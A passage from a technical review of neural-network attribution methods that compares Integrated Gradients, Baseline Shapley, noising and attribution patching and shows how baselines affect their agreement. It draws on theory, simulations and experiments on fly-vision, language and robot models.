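With a baseline of zeros, the case is easy to derive. At every point on the line from (0, 0) to (x₁, x₂), the larger component is the one that was larger at the end (or smaller in size, if both are negative), because both move in proportion. If x₁ > x₂, the output along the whole line is αx₁, so the slope is x₁'s alone and IG gives (x₁, 0). If x₂ > x₁, it gives (0, x₂). The Baseline Shapley score of x₁ is the average of its effects when it switches on first and when it switches on second:

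½ × [max(x₁, 0) + max(x₁, x₂) − max(x₂, 0)]

For max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.9), and Baseline Shapley gives (0.55, 0.45). At (0.9, 1), IG gives (0, 1), while Baseline Shapley changes only slightly, to (0.45, 0.55). When the inputs are exactly equal, the entire IG path lies along the kink, and the scores depend on which slope the software assigns there. Noising gives (0.1, 0) at (1, 0.9), so it would miss almost all of the main head's contribution. IG is therefore less dependable for finding pairs of heads that cover for each other than its equal split for min(1, x₁ + x₂) suggests.

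### When IG and Baseline Shapley coincide

Those halves follow from symmetry. The two components played identical roles and had identical values, so any method that treats them alike and divides up the full change has to give each 1/2. Agreement on such a function is therefore weak evidence that the methods will agree on other functions.

Feng and colleagues prove that the two methods also agree, for any baseline, on products in which no component has an exponent above 1, such as x₁x₂x₃. They therefore agree on any sum of such products, even if the sum also includes curved functions of single components. h₁h₂ is such a product, which is why IG's scores of (3.5, 1.5) lay exactly halfway between the noising scores of (4, 2) and the denoising scores of (3, 1).

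Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, extend the result to products that apply the same function h, which can be curved, to each component, such as h(z₁)h(z₂). Each component is first rescaled to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at its actual value. Baseline Shapley divides the change equally among the components in the product because of symmetry, and IG gives the same equal split. The two methods also agree on sums of such products, each with its own h. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the result covers x₁²x₂² but not x₁x₂². Hama and colleagues call the interactions they cover "still quite special" because swapping the components involved leaves them unchanged.

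Outside these cases, choosing between the two methods means choosing between properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists requirements that both methods meet. For example, a feature that the model ignores scores zero, and converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change its score. For each method, there is one further requirement that singles it out.

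IG satisfies proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. IG gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46 because it splits equally the 90 that comes from terms containing both features.

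Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's actual value never lowers its score. IG violates this on min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline. With x₂ fixed at 1 and x₁ at 0.9, x₁ is the smaller variable along the whole path from the baseline, so IG gives it the full 0.9. When x₁ rises to 1.1, x₂ becomes the smaller variable and IG's score for x₁ drops to 0, while Baseline Shapley's rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi find IG's answer reasonable because the smaller variable limits the output, but they don't say which method is better for this function.

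The two methods also run the model on different intermediate states. IG moves all the components from their baseline values to their actual values together, while Baseline Shapley uses hybrids in which some components have their actual values and others their baseline values. In a photograph, a hybrid mixes real pixels with black ones, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic than a dimmed picture. IG's advantage is less obvious inside a language model, because every patching experiment creates hybrids, and each component in a hybrid at least has a value from a real run.

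They also show how the Shapley method turns into IG. They split each component's move into m small steps, treat every step as a separate participant, and compute Shapley values for all the steps. When m is large, a random order advances all the components at nearly the same rate, so the path stays close to the diagonal, and for a smooth function the scores approach those of IG.

Apollo Research has another reason to prefer IG for hidden layers. A layer's activation is a vector, which researchers can describe with many sets of axes. IG follows the straight line from the baseline to the activation, which is the same whichever axes they pick. Switching coordinates one at a time follows a path that depends on the axes and may take the activations outside the region where they normally lie. This is a good argument when the components are individual coordinates of a layer, but it is weaker when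 they are whole attention heads, because the architecture then determines what the researcher switches.

### The wider family of methods

Deng and colleagues show that fourteen attribution methods are all weighted sums of solo and interaction terms, and differ in the weights. One of the fourteen is noising an input feature, which they call Occlusion-1. Gradient times input uses only first-order solo terms and ignores every interaction. DeepLIFT Rescale passes scores back through the network layer by layer, and within each layer it divides interactions the way IG does. DeepSHAP divides them within each layer the way Shapley values do. Some methods give a feature credit for interactions it takes no part in. For example, occluding a whole patch of an image assigns every pixel in the patch the effect of the entire patch.

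Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all the terms, assign each term only to the features involved, and allocate it exactly once. Six of the fourteen methods pass, including IG, Expected Gradients and Shapley values. Noising fails because it assigns the full value of each interaction to every feature in it. Methods that pass all three tests can still divide a term differently among its features, as the reversed ranking of x₁ and x₂ showed, and Deng and colleagues say that passing does not make a method ideal.

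Their numerical check supports the formulas in a narrow case. On a small network trained on handwritten digits, scores rebuilt from first- and second-order terms came within 3 per cent of each method's own scores. But the baseline was the same image with random noise added. Higher-order terms matter less when the baseline is closer to the input, so the check doesn't show that two orders would be enough for a distant baseline such as a black image or a different prompt.

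### Do the scores have to add up?

Noising does not satisfy completeness when the requirement is applied to each term separately. Sundararajan and Najmi define attribution as dividing the whole difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features, so completeness is part of the problem. The commenter on Apollo Research's post who rejected completeness would not accept this definition, either for neural networks or for dividing credit in general.

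The example of two interchangeable heads shows the advantages and disadvantages of each approach. Suppose an engineer uses the scores to predict how much the output will fall after removing one or both heads.

| Heads removed | Actual fall | Predicted from noising | Predicted from IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising measures the effect of removing each component alone, while completeness guarantees that IG scores add up to the effect of removing everything. No pair of scores can match both here, because the single removals require two scores of 0, which can't add up to 1. When components interact, one score per component can't capture both the individual effects and the total.

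Completeness is therefore necessary for dividing a total but irrelevant to predicting the effect of a single change. For example, calculating what share of an insurance premium comes from the driver's age requires scores that add up to the premium. Testing whether a model still performs well without a certain head requires a noising score, which is no more useful for this purpose if it adds up with the other heads' scores.

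Even defenders of completeness give it up when the task changes. Apollo Research wanted one figure for how strongly two features interact across a dataset. Positive and negative IG scores can cancel when averaged, so Apollo used their root mean square instead. It concedes that the result is no longer complete but reports that it seems to work in practice.

A researcher can also report the interactions separately instead of dividing them among the components. With two components, the runs for noising and denoising already include all four corner outputs, so computing D(1,2) takes no extra runs. In a larger model, a component's noising score minus its denoising score equals the sum of all the interaction terms that contain it. This difference is −1 for each head in the backup example and +1 for each variable in x₁x₂² + 0.2x₁. A large difference is a sign that methods will disagree about that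 component. A difference of zero is weaker evidence that they will agree, because positive and negative interactions may have cancelled.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes a more general case against relying on complete methods, starting from how people use the scores. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering some feature would help. An auditor wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both are asking how the output would change if one feature changed slightly and the others stayed fixed.

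The theorem treats this as a choice between two hypotheses. Within a distance δ of the feature's current value, the output follows either a curve g₀ or a different curve g₁. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting g₀, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising g₁, each for the least favourable model that fits the description. For any method that is complete and linear, including IG and Shapley values,

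specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who tosses a coin instead of using the scores also reaches 1, so using the scores isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, each feature gets the same score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The first main assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small interval, as a black image or a row of zeros normally does. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either curve near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

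The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. For example, take two models with a single feature x, where the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A computes f(x) = x. Model B rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then follows 2 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from the input raises A's output and lowers B's. By bending the function between the baseline and the input, one can combine any local behaviour with any score.

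The theorem doesn't cover noising, because noising scores need not add up. But noising still can't distinguish the two models in the example, since replacing 1 with 0 lowers the output by 1 in both. This failure comes from the distance to the baseline, so giving up completeness would not fix it. Bilodeau and colleagues name both completeness and dependence on a distant baseline as causes of failure. They also prove that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and here it does distinguish the models, with a slope of +1 for A and −1 for B.

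The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that we can't rule out an awkward model from the scores, but it doesn't show that training usually produces one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for the simple curves f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

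They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range. IG and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based scores, were close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and whether the feature mattered at all. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images they were also no better than guessing, so the difficulty with images isn't limited to complete methods.

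The theorem concerns what a user can infer from IG's scores, but later summaries sometimes overstate it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, although IG meets the requirements in question, completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about rankings of strongly correlated features.

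The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when a component is changed all the way to its replacement value, which patching measures in a single run. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend testing local questions directly. They cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Effects that cancel could also produce such a value, and the way to find out is to drop the rule and compute the benefit again.

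## How closely the scores agree in experiments

The algebra shows that aligned methods can divide credit differently, but not how much their scores differ in a trained network. To measure the difference, a researcher has to patch every component separately and compare the effects with the attribution scores. A large language model has too many components for this, but it is manageable in a model with a few hundred.

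### All 604 connections in a model of fly vision

Dhawan ran the most direct test of this kind in a preprint from October 2026, using flyvis, the model of the fruit fly's visual system mentioned earlier. The model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, and about 1.5 million contacts between them, which fall into 604 classes according to the types of neuron they join. Its developers trained it to estimate motion in film clips and released 50 trained versions. Dhawan tested the attribution methods on the ten with the lowest recorded error.

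The test covers two behaviours. The forward response is the motion that the model's output indicates in the true direction of a drifting striped pattern. The reversed response comes from a pattern whose light and dark stripes swap at every step, for which all ten models' outputs indicate motion in the opposite direction.

For each behaviour, Dhawan replaced the signal of one class of connection at a time, left the other 603 intact, and recorded what share of the response disappeared. The replacement was zero, the connection's average signal over films with motion in other directions (the held-out mean), or its signal during the film for the other behaviour (the counterfactual). Dhawan measured everything three times and found the same 20 largest effects each time, though the order of effects close to zero was less reliable.

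Dhawan then scored the connections with IG and EAP and compared the scores with the measured effects in three ways:

- Spearman correlation compares the order of all 604 connections. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a connection from the true top 20 gets a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5.
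- Precision@20 is the share of a method's own top 20 that belongs to the true top 20. Guessing gives about 0.03.

| Method | Baseline of the scores | Replacement in patching | Spearman, forward | Spearman, reversed | AUROC | Precision@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| EAP | zero | held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| EAP | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
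| EAP | zero | counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| EAP | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |
| IG | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| IG | zero | held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| IG | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| IG | zero | counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| IG | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |

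Aligning the baselines made the full rankings agree much more closely. The average Spearman correlation between EAP scores and the effects measured by held-out mean replacement rose from 0.126 with a zero baseline to 0.872 with the held-out mean as the baseline. The models, the method and the measured effects stayed the same. IG's correlations also rose, but only to 0.565 and 0.385.

AUROC hardly reflects the mismatch, since it stays above 0.91 in every row. The true top 20 make up only 3 per cent of the list. Suppose a method puts them first, in the right order, and shuffles the other 584 at random. Its AUROC and precision@20 are both 1, but its Spearman correlation is only about 0.1. Someone who reported only AUROC could therefore conclude from these scores that the baseline makes little difference.

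However, the mismatch also affected how the important connections were ranked. Among connections with a measured effect in the top 100, aligning EAP raised the Spearman correlation from 0.132 to 0.783. Although every row has a high AUROC, the best precision@20 is 0.655, so even aligned EAP put only about 13 of the 20 most important connections in its top 20.

These results were better than Dhawan expected. Dhawan had written a prediction into the code beforehand that AUROC for the reversed response would be 0.75 or lower in at least six of the ten models, but the average was 0.94 to 0.95.

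The mismatch could also have led to a false conclusion about which kinds of connection attribution methods miss. Dhawan counted a connection as missed if it was in the true top 20 but not in the method's top 40. When the scores used a zero baseline and the patching used averages from the same film, inhibitory connections, which reduce the activity of the neurons they reach, made up 56 per cent of those IG missed and 63 per cent of those EAP missed. They made up only about 48 per cent of the true top 20, so both methods seemed to miss inhibitory connections disproportionately. When both the scores and the patching used held-out means, the figures were 44 per cent for IG and 50 per cent for EAP, against 43 to 46 per cent of the true top 20, and the apparent bias disappeared.

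Dhawan concludes that the disagreement comes largely from a mismatch between the attribution and the question, rather than from a failure of the methods. The EAP results support this well. The IG results support it less, because IG agreed only moderately with patching even after alignment, and hardly at all for the reversed response with counterfactual replacement.

All ten models in this single-author preprint are separately trained copies of one architecture. In six of them, the reversed response was no more than about 2 per cent of the forward response, so it is a poor basis for judging the size of an effect. The held-out films showed the same kinds of pattern as the test films, so even the held-out means may contain some information about the test.

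### Why aligned IG may have agreed less

EAP matched the patching results better than IG for all three replacements, although EAP uses only one slope per connection and IG averages 20. Inaccurate integration is unlikely to be the reason, because repeated calculations gave almost identical rankings and, with the held-out mean, the median gap between the sum of the IG scores and the change in output was about 0.6 per cent of the clean output.

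The joint path is a more likely explanation, though Dhawan did not test this. EAP measures each connection's slope with all the others intact, as in the noising run. IG measures most of its slopes with all 604 connections partly replaced, which matters when connections interact.

This can change the ranking. Suppose the output is 0.4a + bcd, where a is the strength of a direct connection and b, c and d are the strengths of three connections in a chain. All strengths are 1 and the baseline is zero.

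| Method | a | Each of b, c and d |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0.4 | 1 |
| EAP | 0.4 | 1 |
| IG | 0.4 | 1/3 |

Cutting any link removes the chain's whole contribution, so noising ranks each link above *a*. IG divides that contribution among the three links, so it ranks *a* first. In a chain of ten links, each would get only a tenth. Signals in a visual system pass through several neurons in a row, so flyvis probably contains many such chains.

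The model also has loops, however, which can make IG agree with noising better than EAP does. If a signal passes through the same connection twice, the connection's strength is squared in the output. For f = w² with w = 1 and a zero baseline, noising and IG both give 1, but EAP gives 2. If the joint path explains the results, chains must have had a larger effect than loops.

One could test the explanation by also measuring each connection's denoising effect. For pairwise products such as h₁h₂, IG lies halfway between the noising and denoising effects. If such interactions are the main cause, IG should agree better with the average of the two effects than with the noising effect alone.

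### Simulations with known effects

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) also traces most disagreement to baselines. Koenen and Wright found, as earlier researchers had, that popular attribution methods often rank the features of the same case differently. They used COMPAS, a standard dataset about criminal defendants. But when they compared a single feature's scores across many cases, most methods other than the plain gradient agreed closely.

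Both findings can be true at once. For example, a model might compute x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.2, a baseline of zeros gives IG scores of (1, 2.2), so x₂ ranks first. Using the averages as the baseline gives (1, 0.2), so x₂ ranks last. But the two baselines give scores for x₂ that differ by 2 in every case, so those scores are perfectly correlated across cases.

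Koenen and Wright then simulated data with known effects for every feature. Each outcome was the sum of separate effects from 12 features, plus noise. Numerical features had linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous effects, and some simulations used categorical features instead. They trained dense neural networks on the data, repeated each setting 200 times, and correlated each feature's scores with its true effects over 1,000 test cases.

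When the numerical features were standardised to have an average of zero, most methods tracked the true effects and therefore agreed with one another. When the average was not zero, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable, especially for more complicated effects. Setting the baseline to each feature's average corrected this for IG.

Some differences remained. Gradient times input still handled non-linear effects poorly, because it uses only one slope. The number of references also affected the rankings. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features influenced the outcome, and the task was to identify them by the size of their scores. IG with the average case as its baseline did clearly worse than methods that average their scores over many references, although the two had performed almost equally well in the correlation test. Koenen and Wright suggest that using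 the average case may disrupt the rankings, or that averaging over references may give irrelevant features scores closer to zero.

The plain gradient did not track the size of the effects, but it identified the relevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear. This makes sense because a relevant linear feature has a large slope even when its value is average.

The simulations are good evidence that different baselines alone can make similar methods look contradictory, but much weaker evidence that baselines explain most disagreement in general. The simulated outcomes were sums of single-feature functions, for which IG, Baseline Shapley and patching agree once their baselines are aligned. The features were also uncorrelated, so few other causes of disagreement remained. Koenen and Wright leave interactions between features to future work.

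### What a single slope misses

Attribution patching can disagree with activation patching even when both use the same pair of activations, because it relies on a single slope.

Syed and colleagues measured this error in 2023 for the connections of a small transformer that completes descriptions of Python functions. The two sets of scores had an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52), meaning that a straight-line fit to one set accounts for 27 per cent of the variance in the other. Accurate estimates of patching effects therefore don't explain why EAP was good at recovering the known circuits.

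Syed and colleagues conclude from the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching roughly doubles the true effects, but the slope doesn't show this. If they fitted the line by ordinary least squares, its slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two sets of scores' standard deviations. Since the correlation is 0.52, the standard deviations would then be almost equal, and the slope would be below 1 because the scores agree poorly. The bent curves of the individual outliers are better evidence of overestimation.

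Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error mathematically. If δ is the distance from the current activation to the replacement, then for a smooth metric M

true effect − estimated effect = ½ × M″ × δ² + smaller terms

where M″ is the curvature of the metric at the current activation. When the activation is a vector, M″δ² becomes δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For example, let M = h² and replace h = 3 with h = 1. The true effect is 1 − 9 = −8. The slope at 3 is 6, so attribution patching gives 6 × (−2) = −12. The correction is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, which brings the estimate to exactly −8.

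In this formula, the error also depends on which baseline the two methods share. Halving δ halves the estimated effect but cuts the main part of the error to a quarter. A counterfactual activation close to the clean one therefore tends to give a more accurate estimate than a distant one.

Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate as a warning sign. In the example, this ratio is 4/12, or about 0.33. A ratio near 1 means curvature could change the sign of the score. Computing the correction takes about three times as long as one ordinary backward pass, so they suggest scoring every component with attribution patching first and correcting only those with a high ratio.

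The correction relies on a smooth response. In the saturated example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x = 2, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the corrected estimate for replacing 2 with 0 is still zero, while the true change is −1. Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU, but a nearly flat region causes much the same problem.

### Where the errors occur in language models

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in the estimates comes from the network downstream of the patched unit, rather than from the curved function the unit applies to its input. Across three model families, the full curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the unit's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the unit's own curvature made them worse, with errors above 750 per cent.

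LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activations before each block of a transformer, was another possible cause of error. Nanda had called it a particularly thorny source of non-linearity for attribution patching. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested attribution patching on GPT-2 Small, on a copy retrained to work without LayerNorm, and on a copy that had the same kind of extra training but kept LayerNorm. It patched the running total between blocks, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate. Removing LayerNorm didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

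The errors follow patterns that make them easier to correct. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. Errors on a single prompt also tended to have the same sign, and a component with a large error on one prompt tended to have a similar error on others.

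Most comparisons report average scores, but averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily remove the error in attribution patching. If attribution patching overestimates a component's score by 0.2 on every prompt, the average is also 0.2 too high.

Zhang and colleagues use these patterns to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, they patch a small sample of components exactly, find the median error and add it to every unchecked estimate. If the errors in the sample are −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, for example, they lower each unchecked estimate by 0.2. They use their remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using all the patches on the components with the largest estimates.

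When there are many prompts, a separate correction to each component's attribution patching scores can be learned from a few prompts on which that component has been patched. For the attention heads of two models with seven and eight billion parameters, this reduced the error in estimated average effects on a fact-recall task by 75 to 79 per cent. Averaging the exact measurements from those few prompts alone gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as those of the corrected estimates, so the attribution patching scores evidently carried useful information despite their bias.

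A rough ranking is enough for some purposes. *Weight Patching* (2026), whose method transfers a model's weights instead of its activations, reports that a gradient estimate found a substantial share of the most important attention heads and neurons. The estimate ranked the heads in a few seconds, while exact patching took hundreds or thousands of seconds. The paper still uses exact patching to confirm the results.

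*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that attribution patching scores in small, fully trained transformers were negatively correlated with the measured effects. It links this to gradients too small to be informative, and uses IG on the components instead.

Attribution patching can be badly wrong when the metric is a loss. Suppose the loss is (h − 1)² and training has left h at 1.01, just past the best value of 1. Replacing h with 0 raises the loss from nearly 0 to 1. But the slope at 1.01 is 0.02, so attribution patching predicts a change of −1.01 × 0.02, or about −0.02. This estimate is far too small and has the wrong sign. IG along the line from 0 to 1.01 recovers the full change.

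*RelP* (2025) keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a score back through the network by fixed rules. Li and Subramani explain that this changes the backward pass but not the model's forward computation. RelP can therefore use the same baseline as attribution patching, and a comparison with that baseline tests only the coefficients.

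### Two robot models with opposite results

Attribution patching can be much more accurate on one model than on another that does similar work. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot's movements.

The researchers altered the instructions by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the whole text. They then ran the model on each altered instruction, restored the clean activations layer by layer, and measured the change in the model's error. Attribution patching estimated the same changes from the same activations, so the baselines matched.

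| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it reflects their size as well as their order. Attribution patching scores agreed closely with activation patching scores for GR00T, but hardly at all for π0.5. The reported p-value implies about 60 pairs of scores for π0.5, which is enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

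Reversed directions produced some of the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative, from about −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions hardly changed the Pearson correlation and raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.251, so the estimates also agreed poorly with the measurements for the other directions.

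The cause isn't clear. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that non-linear effects accumulate over the layers after the patch, which would make the estimates worst in early layers. They describe the early layers as the worst in one passage, but in another they say that, for all changes except reversed directions, the estimates were reasonably good in early layers and got worse later. The two models also differ in too many ways for the experiment to show which design difference matters.

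A researcher who moves to a new model therefore needs to check attribution patching against exact patching on that model, even if the estimates worked well on a similar one. The check should include components with small estimated scores, because patching only the components with the highest scores would miss cases like the four layers in π0.5.

### Integration steps and blended states

IG avoids the error of relying on one slope, but averaging too few slopes also causes error. The size of this error depends on how many steps there are and where they fall. For f(x) = x³, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the exact IG score is 1.

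| Steps | Slope at the end of each step | Slope at the middle of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.155 | 0.9975 |
| 20 | 1.076 | 0.9994 |

Taking slopes at the end of each step gives too much weight to the last part of the line. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves this error, while with slopes taken in the middle of each step, it cuts the error to a quarter. Scores from two programs that both run "IG with 20 steps" can therefore differ by several per cent, even with the same baseline and model.

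Using curvature can also reduce the number of steps. Zhang and Wang divide the change from the current activation to the replacement into K parts and apply their correction at each one. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². In their hardest test on smaller models, this method was more accurate than IG with less than a third of the computation. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced the error by up to 82 per cent with five parts.

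The IG in this comparison changes one component at a time, so both methods approach the exact patching effects. The new method needs fewer steps to do so. Zhang and Wang estimate that this kind of IG takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with eight billion parameters or more.

The blends along the path may also be off-distribution. On a one-component path, unusual outputs partway along can't change the final score. If the output rises and then falls back, the positive and negative slopes cancel, leaving only the difference between the two ends. On a joint path, however, the rise and the fall may be attributed to different components, as they were for x₁(1 − x₁)x₂. A joint path can therefore disagree with patching because of states that occur in neither the clean run nor any patching run.

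The hybrid states in exact patching can be off-distribution too, so close agreement between one-component IG and patching doesn't show that either reflects the model's normal behaviour.

When aligned IG and patching disagree, the one-component check on the code can help narrow down the cause. If the code passes and doubling the number of steps on the joint path hardly changes the scores, the remaining gap comes from moving the components together, and adding more steps will not close it.

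## Ranking methods when the test has its own baseline

When two attribution methods disagree, researchers often test which one describes the model better. Most of these tests remove the parts that a method ranks highest and record how the output changes. Removing a part of an image or a network means replacing it with another value. The test therefore has its own baseline, and a method that uses the same baseline can score higher for that reason alone.

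### Deletion and insertion tests

The deletion test replaces all of an image's pixels one at a time, from the highest attribution score to the lowest, and records the model's output for the correct class after each replacement. If the highest scores belong to pixels that the model relies on, the output falls quickly and the area under the output curve is small.

The insertion test starts from a fully replaced image and restores the original pixels, again from the highest score to the lowest. A good ranking makes the output rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so a method can get their sizes badly wrong and still do well.

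The earlier linear model, f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3), shows how much the replacement value matters. IG ranked x₂ first with a baseline of zeros and x₁ first with the baseline (0, 3). The plain gradient, (2, 1), also ranks x₁ first. The table gives the sum of the outputs after each removal, so lower is better.

| Order of removal | Replace with (0, 0) | Replace with (0, 3) | Subtract 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
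| x₂ first (IG from zeros) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 |
| x₁ first (IG from (0, 3), plain gradient) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 |

IG from zeros scores best when the test replaces features with zeros, and IG from (0, 3) scores best when the test uses (0, 3). In every linear model, no removal order scores better than the one given by IG from the test's own replacement values. If feature i has weight wᵢ, value xᵢ and replacement value rᵢ, removing it lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is also its IG score from the baseline r. A reduction made early lowers every later output too, so the sum of the outputs is smallest when the features with the highest IG scores are removed first.

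*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves this for replacement with zeros. In a linear model, gradient times input, occlusion (replacing one feature at a time) and RISE (averaging the output over randomly masked copies of the input) rank features in the same order as IG with a zero baseline, so they are optimal too.

They then consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. The expected change in the output depends on the feature's weight but not its value. They conclude that the plain gradient is optimal for this test, as is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

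The proof appears to have a sign error. The noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the expected output. In the example, the expected outputs add up to 12.5 if x₁ goes first and 12 if x₂ does, so the plain gradient scores worse. If the test subtracts the noise, as in the last column of the table, the plain gradient scores better. With noise centred on zero, the expected output never changes and every order scores the same. The broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because replacing features with zeros and subtracting noise favour opposite orders in the same model.

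### Fifteen methods on one image classifier

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier, using over 2,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The replacements they tried were several kinds of noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local changes such as shuffling nearby pixels, and filters that keep only some spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking changed considerably from one replacement to another. Deletion rankings on a vision transformer were just as unreliable.

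The insertion rankings on ResNet50 looked much more stable. This is surprising because, in a linear model, the same orders are optimal for both tests, so insertion should depend on the replacement as much as deletion does.

To explain the difference, Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the altered images were to the model by comparing its internal representation of each one with that of the closest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, and about 80 per cent of the deletion score from images still close to it.

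An insertion test begins with a fully replaced image, so in its early steps the model receives a few real pixels surrounded by noise or a flat colour. Picard and colleagues argue that methods score well when their top pixels quickly move the model away from its response to the replaced image, largely regardless of which replacement is used. If so, the stable ranking would be weak evidence of which pixels the model uses on ordinary photographs.

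The measurements show where the insertion score comes from, but they don't prove that this causes the stability. Insertion rankings on the vision transformer were slightly unstable, even though that test also started from fully replaced images. Recomputing the rankings from only the steps where the images are close to the training data would test the explanation more directly. If it is right, the rankings should then vary more with the replacement.

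### Looking for a neutral replacement

A fair test seems to need a replacement that removes information without producing strange images. None of the standard replacements Picard and colleagues tried did both. Those that lowered the model's logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data. Most of the replacements weren't neutral either, because the model still confidently predicted some class when the whole image was replaced.

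A generative model could fill the gaps with realistic content, but that can restore the evidence the test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test deletes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow. They conclude that the replacement shouldn't depend on the image. Geiger and colleagues concluded that medical baselines should depend on the image, although a hospital's stamp can survive in their generated scans, much as the snow does in the husky example.

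Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that sets every activation entering the model's last layer to zero, so that only that layer's bias terms determine the output. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and change only the phases. The resulting image removed more information than standard replacements while staying closer to the training data.

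This is an improvement, but the test still isn't neutral between methods. If IG used the same generated image as its baseline, it would have the same advantage that IG with a zero baseline has when the test uses zeros. The generated image also differs from model to model, so deletion scores for two models would come from different replacements.

### Blurred baselines and blurred pixels

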